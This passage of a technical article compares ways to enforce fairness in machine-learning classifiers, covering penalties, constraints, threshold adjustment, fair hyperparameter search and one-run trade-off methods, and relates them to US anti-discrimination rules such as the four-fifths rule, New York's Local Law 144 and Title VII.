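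Cruz and colleagues, several of them at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, also tested the methods on more than 500,000 applications for online bank accounts, 1% of them fraudulent. The bank could wrongly block at most 5% of honest applicants, and the researchers wanted that rate to be equal across age groups. FairGBM caught 65.9% of the fraud with a fairness of 87.5%. Random search had a similar fairness, 84.6%, but caught only 37.4%. Grid search was the fairest, at 98.4%, but caught only 23.7%.

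FairGBM and random search can be compared at nearly equal fairness, and the comparison favours FairGBM's constraint by 28 percentage points. But random search's fairness varied by 21 points between trials. FairGBM could also enforce its limit at the bank's operating point, which may account for part of its advantage. Exponentiated gradient could not be included because it gives only yes-or-no answers, so the bank can't adjust a threshold to block the permitted share of applicants.

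These experiments show that enforcing a constraint can add little computation to a single training run, but not how few runs a user needs, because the researchers also chose FairGBM's settings from 100 candidates. They also didn't build a fixed penalty into the same boosting software, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of adjusting the multiplier.

### Adjusting thresholds after training

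A lender can also keep training unchanged and adjust only the decisions. The usual method for equalized odds sets a separate threshold for each group and, if no pair of thresholds satisfies the criterion, makes some decisions at random.

The accuracy loss depends heavily on the tolerance. In the loan example, the lender approves 90% of the good borrowers and 40% of the defaulters in group A, compared with 70% and 15% in group B. The larger gap, between the defaulters, is 0.25. Suppose the lender has lost the scores and can only change decisions by reversing some at random. The table gives the most accurate way to meet each of two tolerances.

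| Tolerance | Change to the decisions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.80 |
| 0.10 | Approve a third of those rejected in group B | 0.77 |
| 0 | Withdraw 15% of approvals in group A and approve 22% of those rejected in group B | 0.73 |

With the scores, the lender could lower group B's threshold instead of picking applicants at random, and would lose less. But closing the last part of the gap would still cause a large loss.

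Experimenters have usually compared thresholds adjusted for exact equality with methods that only reduced the gap. Someone comparing a constrained model that has a gap of 0.10 with thresholds that leave no gap might credit the constraint with four points of accuracy that came from the looser tolerance. Agarwal and colleagues found that threshold adjustment sometimes had a higher error than their reductions method. The remaining gaps were statistically indistinguishable in those cases, but only the reductions method could be set to a chosen tolerance.

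Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, give a way to adjust thresholds to any tolerance. For each group, they plot the true and false positive rates that its thresholds can produce, along with the rates that come from mixing those thresholds. They then choose one point per group to minimize the overall error, with no two points further apart than the tolerance in either rate. This is a linear program, which standard solvers handle in seconds.

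### Unprocessing

Differences between the underlying models can also confuse the comparison. If a constrained neural network beats a logistic regression with adjusted thresholds, the network may just be a better predictor. Cruz and Hardt remove this difference by "unprocessing" the constrained model. They keep its scores but give each group the threshold that makes decisions most accurate, ignoring fairness. This shows how accurate the model could have been without the fairness constraint.

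For example, suppose a constrained model has an accuracy of 0.79 and a gap of 0.05, and an ordinary model has an accuracy of 0.82 and a gap of 0.20. Neither is better on both measures. If unprocessing raises the constrained model's accuracy only to 0.81, the ordinary model produces the better scores. Cruz and Hardt hypothesize that adjusting the ordinary model's thresholds to a gap of 0.05 would give an accuracy of at least 0.79.

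To test this, the researchers combined four kinds of model (boosted trees, random forests, neural networks and logistic regression) with five fairness methods. This gave 20 algorithms, including the four models without a fairness method. Three of the fairness methods (exponentiated gradient, grid search and FairGBM) act during training, and the other two change the data beforehand. The researchers trained 50 models with randomly chosen settings for each algorithm, or 1,000 models per task.

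The tasks were to predict income, employment, health insurance, commuting time and changes of address from the American Community Survey, using 0.6 to 2.3 million records for each task. The researchers ran every task once with four racial groups and once with two. Including a smaller set of medical survey records, there were 11 scenarios and 11,000 models, which would have taken a 64-core machine 14 days to compute.

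In each scenario, they unprocessed all 1,000 models on validation data and picked the most accurate. They then adjusted that model's thresholds to meet unfairness tolerances in steps of 0.01 and compared the results with all 1,000 original models on test data. The adjusted model matched or beat the original models at every level of unfairness in every scenario, within 95% confidence intervals. The original models included some trained with FairGBM, a method whose development Cruz also led.

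With four groups, the most accurate model came from ordinary boosting on two of the five census tasks and from boosting combined with a fairness method on the other three. So a fairness method sometimes helped produce good scores, perhaps because the slowest methods use far more computation, as Cruz and Hardt suggest. But the method's own way of reducing the gap was no better than changing the thresholds afterwards.

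Cruz and Hardt also found that constrained income models, once unprocessed, were about as accurate and as unfair as ordinary ones. Training under a constraint had therefore mainly shifted the effective decision thresholds and left the quality of the scores much the same. A penalty that works in the same way would perform as well as a constraint at equal fairness, unless one of them was poorly tuned. However, the study did not test a penalty in the loss of a neural network or logistic regression. The nearest method it tested was grid search, which uses fixed multipliers.

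Their explanation agrees with the theory of threshold rules. If a model's scores are close to the true probabilities, the best fair classifier needs only the right threshold for each group. Boosted trees trained on a million records probably produce such scores. The argument is weaker when the scores are worse. In some constructed examples, adjusting thresholds is clearly worse than training with the limit. On the medical records, the smallest dataset, the confidence intervals were too wide to rule out a moderate difference. A lender who must use a short scorecard can't start from the best boosted model, and might gain more from fairness training. Results may also differ for images. On photographs of faces, training with the fairness layer was up to 4.3 points more accurate than correcting the scores afterwards.

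Threshold adjustment takes the least work to tune, because the lender can change the tolerance without retraining. It adds little to the training time of a boosted model, whereas exponentiated gradient and grid search took ten to a hundred times as long as ordinary boosting. It also controlled the fairness gap more closely, since models trained under constraints ended up with widely varying gaps. Its main disadvantage is that the lender must know each applicant's group when deciding, whereas a model trained with a penalty or a constraint can work without it.

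Some scenarios were too easy to reveal differences between the methods. With two racial groups, the most accurate models for predicting employment and changes of address already had gaps below 0.01. The most accurate income model had a gap of 0.38 with four groups and 0.16 with two.

### Penalties that resist shortcuts

The form of the penalty can also affect a comparison at equal fairness. The Lehigh researchers penalised the squared gap in selection rates, which a model can shrink by approving fewer people from every group. *FAIRRET* (Buyl, Defrance and De Bie, 2023) defines penalties that a model cannot reduce in this way. The paper's fairret library, which the Prague researchers used on census data, adds such penalties to the loss of any model built in PyTorch, a standard tool for neural networks.

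One family of penalties measures each group's relative distance from the overall rate:

|group's rate / overall rate − 1|

In the loan example, the approval rates are 0.80 and 0.48 and the overall rate is 0.64, so each group's violation is 0.25. If the lender approved only a tenth as many people from each group, the gap would fall from 0.32 to 0.032, but the violations would still be 0.25. The training algorithm would have to bring the ratio of the two rates closer to 1 to reduce the penalty.

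A second family of methods measures how far the model is from the nearest fair one. The algorithm finds the smallest change to the scores that would bring both groups to the current overall rate, and penalises the size of that change. The fairness layer applies a similar change to the scores instead of penalising it.

Buyl and colleagues report that their penalties enforce fairness with little loss of predictive power compared with other methods. They found fairness much harder to enforce for measures whose denominator depends on the predictions, such as precision, the share of approved applicants who repay. In the loan example, precision is 72/80 = 0.90 for group A and 42/48 = 0.875 for group B. Each new approval adds one to the denominator, and also adds one to the numerator if the applicant would repay.

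They also state that the penalised problem becomes equivalent to the constrained one as the penalty weight goes to infinity, but this applies to a tolerance of zero. A user who can accept a gap of 0.05 still has to find the weight that gives it. The Fair Fairness Benchmark of Han and colleagues is a similar PyTorch project but supports fewer definitions of fairness.

### A penalty on COMPAS

Lin and Booth (2026), in *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, report a case where a penalty seems to reduce accuracy very little. They predicted reoffending from the COMPAS records with a logistic regression that penalises the correlation between the predictions and race. Instead of using recorded race, they estimated each person's group from features such as age, sex and a risk score. They then removed from the other features whatever that estimate could explain, and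 trained the model with a penalty weight of 0.3.

The table gives averages and standard deviations over five runs. FairRF penalises correlation with features related to race rather than with race itself.

| Method | Accuracy | Equal-opportunity gap | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness term | 0.681 ± 0.004 | 0.242 ± 0.021 | 0.171 ± 0.015 |
| ConstrainS | 0.674 ± 0.002 | 0.154 ± 0.032 | 0.122 ± 0.031 |
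| FairRF, original results | 0.661 ± 0.009 | 0.166 ± 0.022 | 0.143 ± 0.021 |
| FairRF, rerun by Lin and Booth | 0.676 ± 0.014 | 0.130 ± 0.013 | 0.135 ± 0.007 |
| Lin and Booth, weight 0.3 | 0.678 ± 0.010 | 0.130 ± 0.017 | 0.132 ± 0.008 |

ConstrainS is a penalty method, although Lin and Booth describe it as a fairness-constrained model that knows the true race. It comes from *Towards Fair Classifiers Without Sensitive Attributes* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2021), which adds the size of the covariance between race and the predicted probability to a neural network's loss, without setting a tolerance. The table therefore compares penalties with one another and doesn't show whether constraints lose less accuracy.

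Only some of the differences exceed the variation between runs. The drop in the equal-opportunity gap from 0.242 to 0.130 is more than five times either standard deviation. The 0.003 loss in accuracy is smaller than both standard deviations, so it could easily be due to chance. Lin and Booth's model is 0.004 more accurate than ConstrainS and its gap is 0.024 smaller, but both differences are also within the variation between runs. ConstrainS differs clearly from the model with no fairness term in accuracy and both gaps.

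Even the large drop is hard to interpret, because the rows come from different experiments. Lin and Booth apparently copied the figures for ConstrainS and for the model with no fairness term from Zhao and colleagues, since they match exactly. Those models were neural networks trained on half of the records, whereas Lin and Booth trained a logistic regression on 70%. Zhao and colleagues also measured unfairness differently, by comparing the groups' average scores among people who reoffended. Lin and Booth describe their measure as the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates.

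The results for FairRF give an idea of how much such differences matter. When Lin and Booth reran it, its accuracy was 0.015 higher and its gap 0.036 smaller than in the original results. Both changes are larger than the differences between Lin and Booth's model and ConstrainS.

The estimate of race adds further uncertainty. On COMPAS, it correctly ranks a random pair of people, one from each racial group, 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Lin and Booth warn that they assess fairness relative to the estimated groups, and a poor estimate hides unfairness. If two groups are the same size, the estimate is right for 60% of each, and its mistakes are unrelated to the predictions, a true gap of 0.25 would appear as 0.05.

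On the census income data, the same penalty weight gave an accuracy of 0.837, against 0.845 for ConstrainS and 0.856 with no fairness term. These differences are also smaller than the standard deviation of the accuracy of Lin and Booth's model on that data, which was 0.039. Cruz and Hardt left COMPAS out of their study because other researchers had found measurement bias in the records and leakage of the outcome into the features.

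## Cheaper ways to choose the penalty weight

If a well-tuned penalty is about as accurate as a constraint at equal fairness, the case for constraints depends heavily on how much computation it takes to tune the penalty. The Mila researchers illustrated this with a coarse grid and a bisection that took seven runs. Users of penalties can reduce the computation by choosing the weight as part of a search they would run anyway, or by getting the whole trade-off curve from about one training run.

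### Grid search and bisection

A grid search over several penalties trains one model for every combination of weights, so the number of runs multiplies with each added penalty. With five values per weight, three penalties require 125 runs and five require 3,125.

When there is only one penalty weight to choose, bisection takes far fewer training runs than a fine grid. Suppose a user knows only that the right weight lies between 0.001 and 1,000, and wants to find it to within 10%. A grid that fine takes 146 runs, while bisection on a logarithmic scale takes ten, two at the ends and eight in between.

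Bisection relies on the rule that, with exact training, raising the weight never increases unfairness. Zhang, Chu and colleagues (2021), in *OmniFair*, state this rule without assuming convexity. The reason is simple. Let model 1 be the best at weight λ₁ and model 2 the best at a larger weight λ₂, with errors E₁ and E₂ and unfairness U₁ and U₂. Then

E₁ + λ₁U₁ ≤ E₂ + λ₁U₂ and E₂ + λ₂U₂ ≤ E₁ + λ₂U₁.

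Adding the two inequalities and cancelling the errors leaves (λ₂ − λ₁)(U₂ − U₁) ≤ 0, so U₂ can't exceed U₁. The argument applies only to the training data, and real training can still produce a larger U₂, as the reversals in the Lehigh experiment showed.

OmniFair users state the groups, the fairness measure and a tolerance, and the software finds a suitable λ by repeatedly training an ordinary learner on reweighted records. Zhang and colleagues report that, in the best case, it ran 270 times faster than methods that build fairness into the training algorithm. Users of such a tool never set a penalty weight, so the objection that the weight has no meaning is much weaker. But a search over weights can't find classifier B in the lender's example.

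Plain bisection doesn't work when there are several fairness limits, because changing one weight also shifts the other gaps. OmniFair instead uses hill-climbing, which moves the weights in small steps. Zhang and colleagues found this much more efficient than grid search and more likely to find a model that met every limit.

### Fair Bayesian optimisation

Most users already tune ordinary settings, such as the depth of decision trees or the strength of a regulariser. Perrone, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Bayesian Optimization*, add a fairness limit to that search. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to predict the error of untried settings, along with the uncertainty of each prediction. The expected improvement of a setting is the average amount by which it would beat the best result so far, counting a worse result as zero. The fair version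 also predicts unfairness. It next tries the settings x with the highest value of

expected improvement(x) × P(c(x) ≤ ε)

where c(x) is the unfairness of the resulting model and ε is the tolerance. The best result so far means the most accurate model within the limit. Until the search finds one, it maximises the probability alone.

Suppose the tolerance is 0.05. One candidate has an expected improvement of 0.010 and a predicted gap of 0.06, with a standard deviation of 0.02. Its chance of meeting the limit is 31%, and multiplying that by the expected improvement gives a score of 0.0031. A second candidate has an expected improvement of 0.006 and a predicted gap of 0.03, with the same standard deviation. Its chance of meeting the limit is 84% and its score is 0.0050, so the search tries the second candidate first.

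A model's ordinary settings can affect fairness considerably even when the loss has no fairness term. Perrone and colleagues compared random forests with randomly chosen settings on COMPAS and found that unfairness could fall from 0.13 to 0.04 while accuracy fell from 0.69 to 0.67. Blind replacement would have lowered accuracy to about 0.6 for the same reduction in unfairness, because only slightly more than half of the people in those records did not reoffend.

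Part of the gain probably comes from the models learning less from the data. The settings that most influenced fairness were mostly those that control regularisation, such as maximum tree depth. Perrone and colleagues point out that extreme regularisation makes a model's predictions independent of its inputs, which satisfies every fairness definition they consider. They also measured the models on the same validation data used to choose them, so new data would probably show a somewhat larger gap.

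Each search was limited to 100 runs. With a limit of 0.05 on the demographic parity gap, the fair search reached a good random forest on Adult five times faster than random search. In one example, ordinary Bayesian optimisation kept trying settings that gave accurate but unfair models, and never found a model within the limit. Random search found one, but it was no more accurate than a trivial classifier.

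Perrone and colleagues also compared their search with methods that enforce fairness during training. The table gives validation errors for linear models with a limit of 0.1, after 100 tuning runs for each method.

| Method | Adult | German credit | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| FERM, a constraint | 16.4% | 18.5% | 28.5% |
| Fair search over ordinary settings | 17.5% | 19.6% | 30.7% |
| Covariance constraint of Zafar and colleagues | 18.7% | 27.2% | 41.1% |
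| Adversarial debiasing | 23.7% | 22.7% | 32.7% |

FERM had the lowest error on all three datasets, so ordinary settings are not a full substitute for a fairness method. But the other constraint had the highest error on two of the three. Adversarial debiasing, which trains a second model to guess people's groups from the classifier's predictions, did no better than a trivial classifier on Adult.

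A penalty weight can be one of the settings in this search. Perrone and colleagues used their method to tune the settings of the covariance constraint and adversarial debiasing, and it tended to find better fair models in fewer runs than random search did. The search runs around the training and enforces the fairness limit as a hard constraint on the validation data. For a team that had already planned 100 runs, adding the limit takes almost no extra work. A team that can train a large network only a few times gains little, because the first five runs use random settings.

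### One model for a range of weights

A single network can also learn to act like many models trained with different penalty weights. In *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees*, Taufiq, Ton and Liu (2024) give the network the penalty weight λ as an extra input and vary it at random during training. Small added layers use λ to rescale and shift the network's internal features, so the same parameters can favour accuracy when λ is low and fairness when it is high. After training, the user tries different weights on validation data, which requires new predictions but no retraining, and keeps the smallest weight that meets the tolerance.

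One such model took about 105 minutes to train, while 40 separate penalised models took about 100 minutes each, or 67 hours in total. The single model lost almost no accuracy. As a check, Taufiq and colleagues trained two ordinary penalised models for each of 12 trade-off curves, and had to adjust their estimates for only two curves, both on the Adult dataset. In theory, the single model can match separate ones if it is large enough, but a user can't easily tell whether it is.

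In the same experiments, Taufiq and colleagues compared penalised training with a constrained approach, the reductions method. They judged a model suboptimal if it was less fair than their confidence intervals allowed at its accuracy. By that standard, 2% of the separately trained penalised models were suboptimal, compared with 21% of the constrained models. The 40 constrained models also took about 90 minutes each to train.

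Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *You Only Debias Once*, train two sets of parameters, ω₁ and ω₂, and blend them:

θ = (1 − α)ω₁ + αω₂.

For each batch, the algorithm draws α at random between 0 and 1 and trains a blend of two sets of model parameters with a penalty weight of α. The first set learns to be accurate and the second to be fair, and the user later picks a point on the line between them. Training two models separately and then blending them doesn't work, because the error rate is high halfway between them.

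On tabular data and photographs, the single run gave trade-off curves similar to, and sometimes better than, those from 20 separately trained penalised models. It used twice the memory of one ordinary run and took 36% longer, which is about a fifteenth of the time for 20 runs. The abstract reports a larger saving on employment data, with 100 levels of fairness taking 3.53 seconds instead of 425, but it swaps the two methods' times. In the timing table, one ordinary run took 3.53 seconds and the new method took 4.25. At that rate 100 ordinary runs would take 353 seconds, so the saving is about 83-fold rather than 120-fold.

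The user still has to choose the range of weights before training. When Han and colleagues raised the range's upper limit from 1 to as much as 5, the models became fairer but less accurate. If no weight in the chosen range makes the gap small enough, the user has to train again.

Like weighted sums, these methods can miss some optimal trade-offs whatever the weights. *Learning Pareto Stationary Fronts via Single-Pass Backpropagation* (Celik, Raimundo and Valera, 2026) therefore offers a second way to combine the objectives, which approximately minimises the larger of two weighted shortfalls. Each shortfall is the distance from the best value attainable for that objective alone. In the lender's example, the lowest error is 0.15 and the smallest gap is 0. With a weight of 0.8 on error and 0.2 on the gap, the larger weighted shortfall is 0.040 for A, 0.020 for B and 0.032 for C, so this rule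 selects B.

Their method, MOSEL, feeds the chosen weights only to the later layers of the network, which learn more slowly than the earlier ones. The table compares it with COSMOS, an earlier one-run method, and with an ordinary model that has a separate threshold for each group. On test data, each method's trade-off curve covers some share of the area between the worst observed result and the best conceivable one. The table reports that share, and higher is better.

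| Method | Adult | COMPAS | Credit default | FairFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOSEL, weighted sum | 0.849 | 0.568 | 0.922 | 0.701 |
| MOSEL, larger shortfall | 0.776 | 0.560 | 0.897 | 0.734 |
| COSMOS | 0.830 | 0.567 | 0.905 | 0.176 |
| Group thresholds | 0.618 | 0.645 | 0.925 | 0.708 |

COSMOS did well on the three tabular datasets but poorly on FairFace, where on average only two of the 25 weightings tested gave results that no other weighting beat. So a one-run method can fail on one dataset after working on several others. Group thresholds did best on COMPAS and about as well as MOSEL on credit default and FairFace. They did poorly on Adult, but this is weak evidence against thresholds in general, because Celik and colleagues required equal true positive rates at every point, whereas the method of Cruz and Hardt can allow some difference between groups in exchange for accuracy.

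MOSEL trained as fast as an ordinary network, but Celik and colleagues timed it on a different task, recognising several attributes in photographs. They also trained no separate penalised models on the fairness data, so their results don't show how much accuracy the single run loses. *Learning Heterogeneous Performance-Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Learning* (2025) extends the approach to training across many clients, each of which keeps its own data and has its own trade-off curve.

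### Weights that change during training

A schedule changes λ within a single run, but not every schedule removes the search. *Leveraging Prototypical Representations for Mitigating Social Bias without Demographic Information* (2024) raises the weight according to

λ = λ_max · (2 / (1 + e^(−5p)) − 1)

where p measures progress through training. If p runs from 0 to 1, the weight reaches 85% of its maximum by the halfway point, whatever the fairness gap is by then. This makes early training more stable, but the researchers still ran a grid search over ten values of λ_max, from 0.1 to 100.

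*ERM-MinMaxGAP* (2026), which concerns the recognition of emotions in speech, uses a different rule:

new λ = λ + η · (gap − ε), kept between 0 and λ_max.

Apart from the upper cap, this is the multiplier update of gradient descent-ascent. The method measures the gap on development data, much as Cotter and colleagues set aside data for their multipliers.

If the cap λ_max is lower than the multiplier needed to meet the tolerance, the method ends up as an ordinary penalty. On the invented loss curve from the convex case, a tolerance of 0.10 requires a multiplier of 0.4. If λ_max is 0.3, the weight rises to 0.3 and stays there, and the gap settles at 0.125, above the tolerance.

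*Post-Training Fairness Control* (2026) trains a recommender system for several levels of fairness. It sets each level's weight by adding to the previous weight a multiple of the ratio between the two levels' fairness losses. This saves choosing a weight for every level, but the schedule isn't designed to reach a particular gap. It therefore isn't a multiplier method, in which a positive weight stops changing only when the gap equals a stated tolerance. The formula has no tolerance, and the weight never falls because the ratio can't be negative.

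If a method that adapts the penalty weight as a Lagrange multiplier does well, that is evidence for constraints, even when the researchers call it a penalty. Such methods still need a step size, which *FairALM* (2020) lists among its settings.

### Google's MinDiff penalty

MinDiff shows both how well a penalty can work and how much tuning it can need. Prost, Qian and colleagues (2019), in *Toward a better trade-off between performance and fairness with kernel-based distribution matching*, developed it at Google to equalise false positive rates. An earlier version penalised the correlation between group membership and the scores of people whose true outcome was negative. The newer version compares the groups' whole distributions of scores:

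average similarity within group A + average similarity within group B − 2 × average similarity between the groups.

The similarity of two scores x and y is e^(−(x − y)²/l²), where l is a setting called the kernel length. The sum is zero when the distributions are identical, and it can detect differences that averages miss. For example, it is 1.28 with a kernel length of 0.1 for the two groups of four applicants whose scores both averaged 0.55. With a kernel length of 1, it is only 0.008, so the same λ would have almost no effect.

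Prost and colleagues tested both versions on Adult, averaging 20 training runs for each weight. The correlation penalty cut the gap in false positive rates from 0.14 to 0.02, but accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.65, well below that of a trivial classifier. The kernel penalty brought the gap below 0.01 with an accuracy above 0.83. Changing the form of the penalty therefore made a far larger difference than most of those found between penalties and constraints in other experiments. However, the kernel penalty also required a search over the kernel length, and the gap did not rise or fall steadily with that length. The best lengths were between 0.1 and 0.5.

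Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime*, tested MinDiff on photographs of birds and celebrities, using networks of many sizes, three positive penalty weights and batches of 8, 32 and 128. For smaller networks, the results were very sensitive to batch size, and the researchers concluded that fair training with MinDiff requires time-consuming searches. Trying every combination of those weights and batch sizes takes nine runs for each network before any repeats, and on the bird data they averaged ten runs per experiment.

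Rare groups make such sensitivity plausible. In the celebrity photographs, the task was to recognise blond hair, with a penalty on the difference in missed cases between men and women. Only 15% of the people are blond, and only 6% of those are men, so a random batch of 128 contains about one blond man on average. 31% of batches that size contain none, as do 93% of batches of eight.

Other studies found less sensitivity to batch size. *FairGrad* (2022), which adjusts group weights from the gap in each batch, produced fair linear models on the celebrity data at every batch size tested, though it still recommends larger batches. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) varied the batch size from 32 to 1,024 on seven datasets and found minor, inconsistent effects on fairness. Buyl and colleagues found that one of their penalties, averaged over batches,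 came close to its full-data value at a batch size of about 1,024, and they used 4,096 to be safe. A user with enough memory can often avoid the problem by choosing large batches from the start.

For large networks, Veldanda and colleagues found MinDiff almost completely ineffective. A network that fits every training example makes no errors in either group, so the training gap and the penalty both fall to zero, while the gap on new data remains. Replacing the penalty with a limit on the same training gap would not help, because the network would meet the limit automatically and the limit's multiplier would stay at zero. A limit on selection rates would still bind, because the true outcomes differ between groups. Measuring violations on separate data, as Cotter and colleagues did, would at least reveal the remaining gap.

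Veldanda and colleagues instead kept the networks from fitting the training data so closely. They stopped training early, penalised large parameters, or used flooding, which reverses the training direction whenever the loss falls below a chosen floor. With these measures, the large networks became fairer than the small ones. But each measure has its own setting to tune in addition to the penalty weight.

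### Seeing the whole trade-off curve

A sweep of weights also shows how much accuracy would be lost at other levels of fairness. In the census results of Kamishima and colleagues, reducing the gap from 0.189 to 0.143 lowered accuracy by 0.2 points for each hundredth of the gap. Accuracy fell by 0.44 points per hundredth between 0.143 and 0.050, and by 0.8 between 0.050 and 0.010. A single constrained run with a tolerance of 0.05 would give one accuracy and one gap. Its final multiplier would show how fast the loss was rising at that point, but not how fast it would rise at smaller gaps.

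Taufiq and colleagues argue that users need the curve because its shape depends on the data. Near-perfect fairness was much easier to reach on a collection of online comments than on COMPAS. On celebrity photographs, the gap rose sharply once accuracy passed 90%. A lender with data like that could close most of the gap by giving up very little accuracy, but might never discover this if it fixed its tolerance in advance.

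For a user whose limit is already fixed, much of the curve is irrelevant. Perrone and colleagues compared their fair search with two methods that map the whole curve, using the same number of runs for each on Adult. The mapping methods found better curves overall, but the fair search found better models within the limit because it spent more of its runs there. This is less of a concern with one-run methods, which produce the rest of the curve with little extra computation.

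Anyone choosing a point from the curve also needs to know how precise the curve is. Taufiq and colleagues evaluated one COMPAS model on two different test samples and got visibly different curves. They therefore use held-out data to put confidence intervals around the curve. With 1,000 held-out records, Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval of 4.3 percentage points either side of each measured accuracy, which is more than the accuracy loss in many of these experiments.

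## Legal thresholds and the choice of method

A user with a fixed limit, such as one set by law, has little need for the whole trade-off curve. Ramirez and colleagues argue that a quantity that must stay above or below a meaningful threshold belongs in a constraint, while a penalty may suit one that the user merely wants to encourage. US discrimination law has a well-known threshold, the four-fifths ratio, but meeting or missing it does not by itself settle whether an employer has broken the law.

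### Requirements and preferences

Suppose a lender has promised its regulator a demographic parity gap of at most 0.05. One model has an error rate of 0.18 and a gap of 0.06, and another has an error rate of 0.20 and a gap of 0.05. The penalised objective ranks the first model higher at any penalty weight below 2. A constraint of 0.05 excludes the first model, however accurate it is. Ramirez and colleagues accept that a penalty may give a good balance of accuracy and fairness, but argue that this doesn't fulfil the promise.

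They also warn against the opposite mistake of using a hard constraint that separates acceptable from unacceptable models more sharply than the problem justifies. A lender that just wants a smaller gap has no reason to accept a model with a gap of 0.049 and reject a more accurate one with a gap of 0.051.

Once the user has decided on a constraint, Ramirez and colleagues would choose the algorithm by the structure and size of the problem. If a projection or similar step can move the model directly inside the limit with little computation, they recommend using it. For problems of moderate size, they suggest methods such as sequential quadratic programming, which the Lehigh researchers used. For large networks with no special structure, they recommend starting with multipliers and adding damping if training oscillates.

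All this advice assumes that the user knows which quantity is the requirement. With legal rules, that can be the hardest thing to settle.

### The four-fifths rule in hiring

In 1978, four federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. One of them was the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination. Under the guidelines, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate "will generally be regarded by the Federal enforcement agencies as evidence of adverse impact".

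Suppose an employer hires 60 of 200 male applicants and 33 of 150 female applicants. The selection rates are 30% and 22%, and the disparate impact ratio is 0.73, so the agencies would generally see evidence of adverse impact. Hiring three more women would raise the women's rate to 24% and the ratio to 0.8.

The guidelines say "generally" because they allow exceptions in both directions. A larger difference may not count if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant. The difference in the example is about 1.7 standard errors, below the usual threshold of two. A smaller difference may count if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms. If a large company hired 30% of 20,000 men and 27% of 15,000 women, the ratio would be 0.9, but the difference would be about six standard errors.

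The guidelines let an employer keep using a procedure with clear adverse impact if the employer validates it, according to *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises federal agencies on the law. Validating a procedure means producing evidence that it measures or predicts job performance. The paperwork is heavy, with between 19 and 34 "essential" items depending on the type of study. An employer whose procedure has no adverse impact doesn't have to do a study.

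The four-fifths ratio is a rule of thumb for evidence of discrimination, and falling below it mainly creates work. Zafar and colleagues chose this ratio because the EEOC supported it, though they note that anti-discrimination laws specify no numerical formula.

An employer can still adopt the ratio as its own requirement, for instance to avoid the expense of validation. That policy counts as a requirement under the test of Ramirez and colleagues, even though the rule behind it does not. The employer would then have good reason to train with a constraint, at a ratio somewhat above 0.8 because models often do worse on new applicants.

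### Disclosure in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in 2023, sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must obtain an independent bias audit that reports each group's impact ratio, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The employer in the example would publish a ratio of 0.73. Local Law 144 would allow it to keep using the tool, though other discrimination laws would still apply.

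A disclosure rule does not set a limit on disparity that could be used as a constraint's tolerance. The employer has to decide how much disparity it is willing to publish and defend, and a trade-off curve is more useful for that decision than a single constrained model.

### Less discriminatory alternatives

Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment, has a test that fits neither a fixed limit on unfairness nor a mere preference for less of it. A disparate-impact claim, which concerns a neutral practice that falls more heavily on one group, has three steps:

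1. The person complaining shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. The person complaining can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an alternative practice with less disparate impact.

The Supreme Court described a similar test in 2015 for the Fair Housing Act, which also covers mortgage lending. Under that test, the alternative must have less disparate impact and serve the defendant's "legitimate needs".

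For classifiers, the third step means looking among the models that serve the business need for the one that is least unfair. Zafar and colleagues wrote this down as a training problem in 2017, when they knew of no earlier work on fair classifiers that had addressed business necessity. It reverses their usual one:

minimise U(θ) subject to L(θ) ≤ (1 + γ) · L₀

where L₀ is the lowest loss attainable with no fairness term and γ is the extra loss that the business can bear. A ceiling on the loss acts as a floor on performance. As in their usual problem, U is the size of the covariance.

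On the invented loss curve from the convex case, L₀ is 0.40. Allowing 5% more loss sets a ceiling of 0.42, and the smallest gap under that ceiling is 0.10. A penalty weight of 0.4 gives the same classifier. A company could therefore train at a series of penalty weights and keep the fairest model that performs well enough. In the census results of Kamishima and colleagues, the fairest reported model that meets an accuracy floor of 0.84 has a weight of 5 and a gap of 0.143. Lowering the floor to 0.80 allows a weight of 15 and a gap of 0.050.

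A sweep can find an alternative, but it can't show that no better one exists. In the earlier example of the lender with classifiers A, B and C, suppose the business can tolerate an error rate of 0.18. The reversed problem then selects B. A sweep over weights on the gap finds only A and C, and C's error rate of 0.19 is too high, so the lender would keep A and might wrongly conclude that no fairer model is accurate enough. Constrained training of a neural network can't rule out better models either. The Lehigh researchers' algorithm missed solutions almost five points more accurate than the one it found.

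### How much accuracy an alternative may lose

The value of γ is both a legal and a technical question. The Office of Legal Counsel takes the strictest view, that an alternative must be "equally effective", including in its cost and other burdens. The office takes those two words from Supreme Court decisions and adds them in brackets when it quotes the third step from the statute.

Equal effectiveness corresponds to a γ of zero, which Zafar and colleagues suggest for getting as much fairness as possible without losing accuracy. But if the ordinary classifier is the only one with the lowest loss, a γ of zero leaves no other candidate. The strict standard is easier to meet if effectiveness is measured by accuracy rather than loss, because models with different losses can be equally accurate. In the main FairGBM experiment, for example, the constrained model was about as accurate as ordinary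 boosting and much fairer, so an employer would find it hard to call it less effective. Many of the other fair models described so far lost a point or two of accuracy, which would disqualify them.

Small differences are also hard to prove. If two models disagree about 10% of the people in a test set of 1,225, the size Cotter and colleagues used for COMPAS, the difference between their accuracies has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points. In the office's view, the claim fails if the alternative's effectiveness is reasonably debatable, so this uncertainty favours the employer. An employer might also argue that an alternative model is more burdensome than its own if finding it takes a hundred training runs.

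### Federal policy since April 2025

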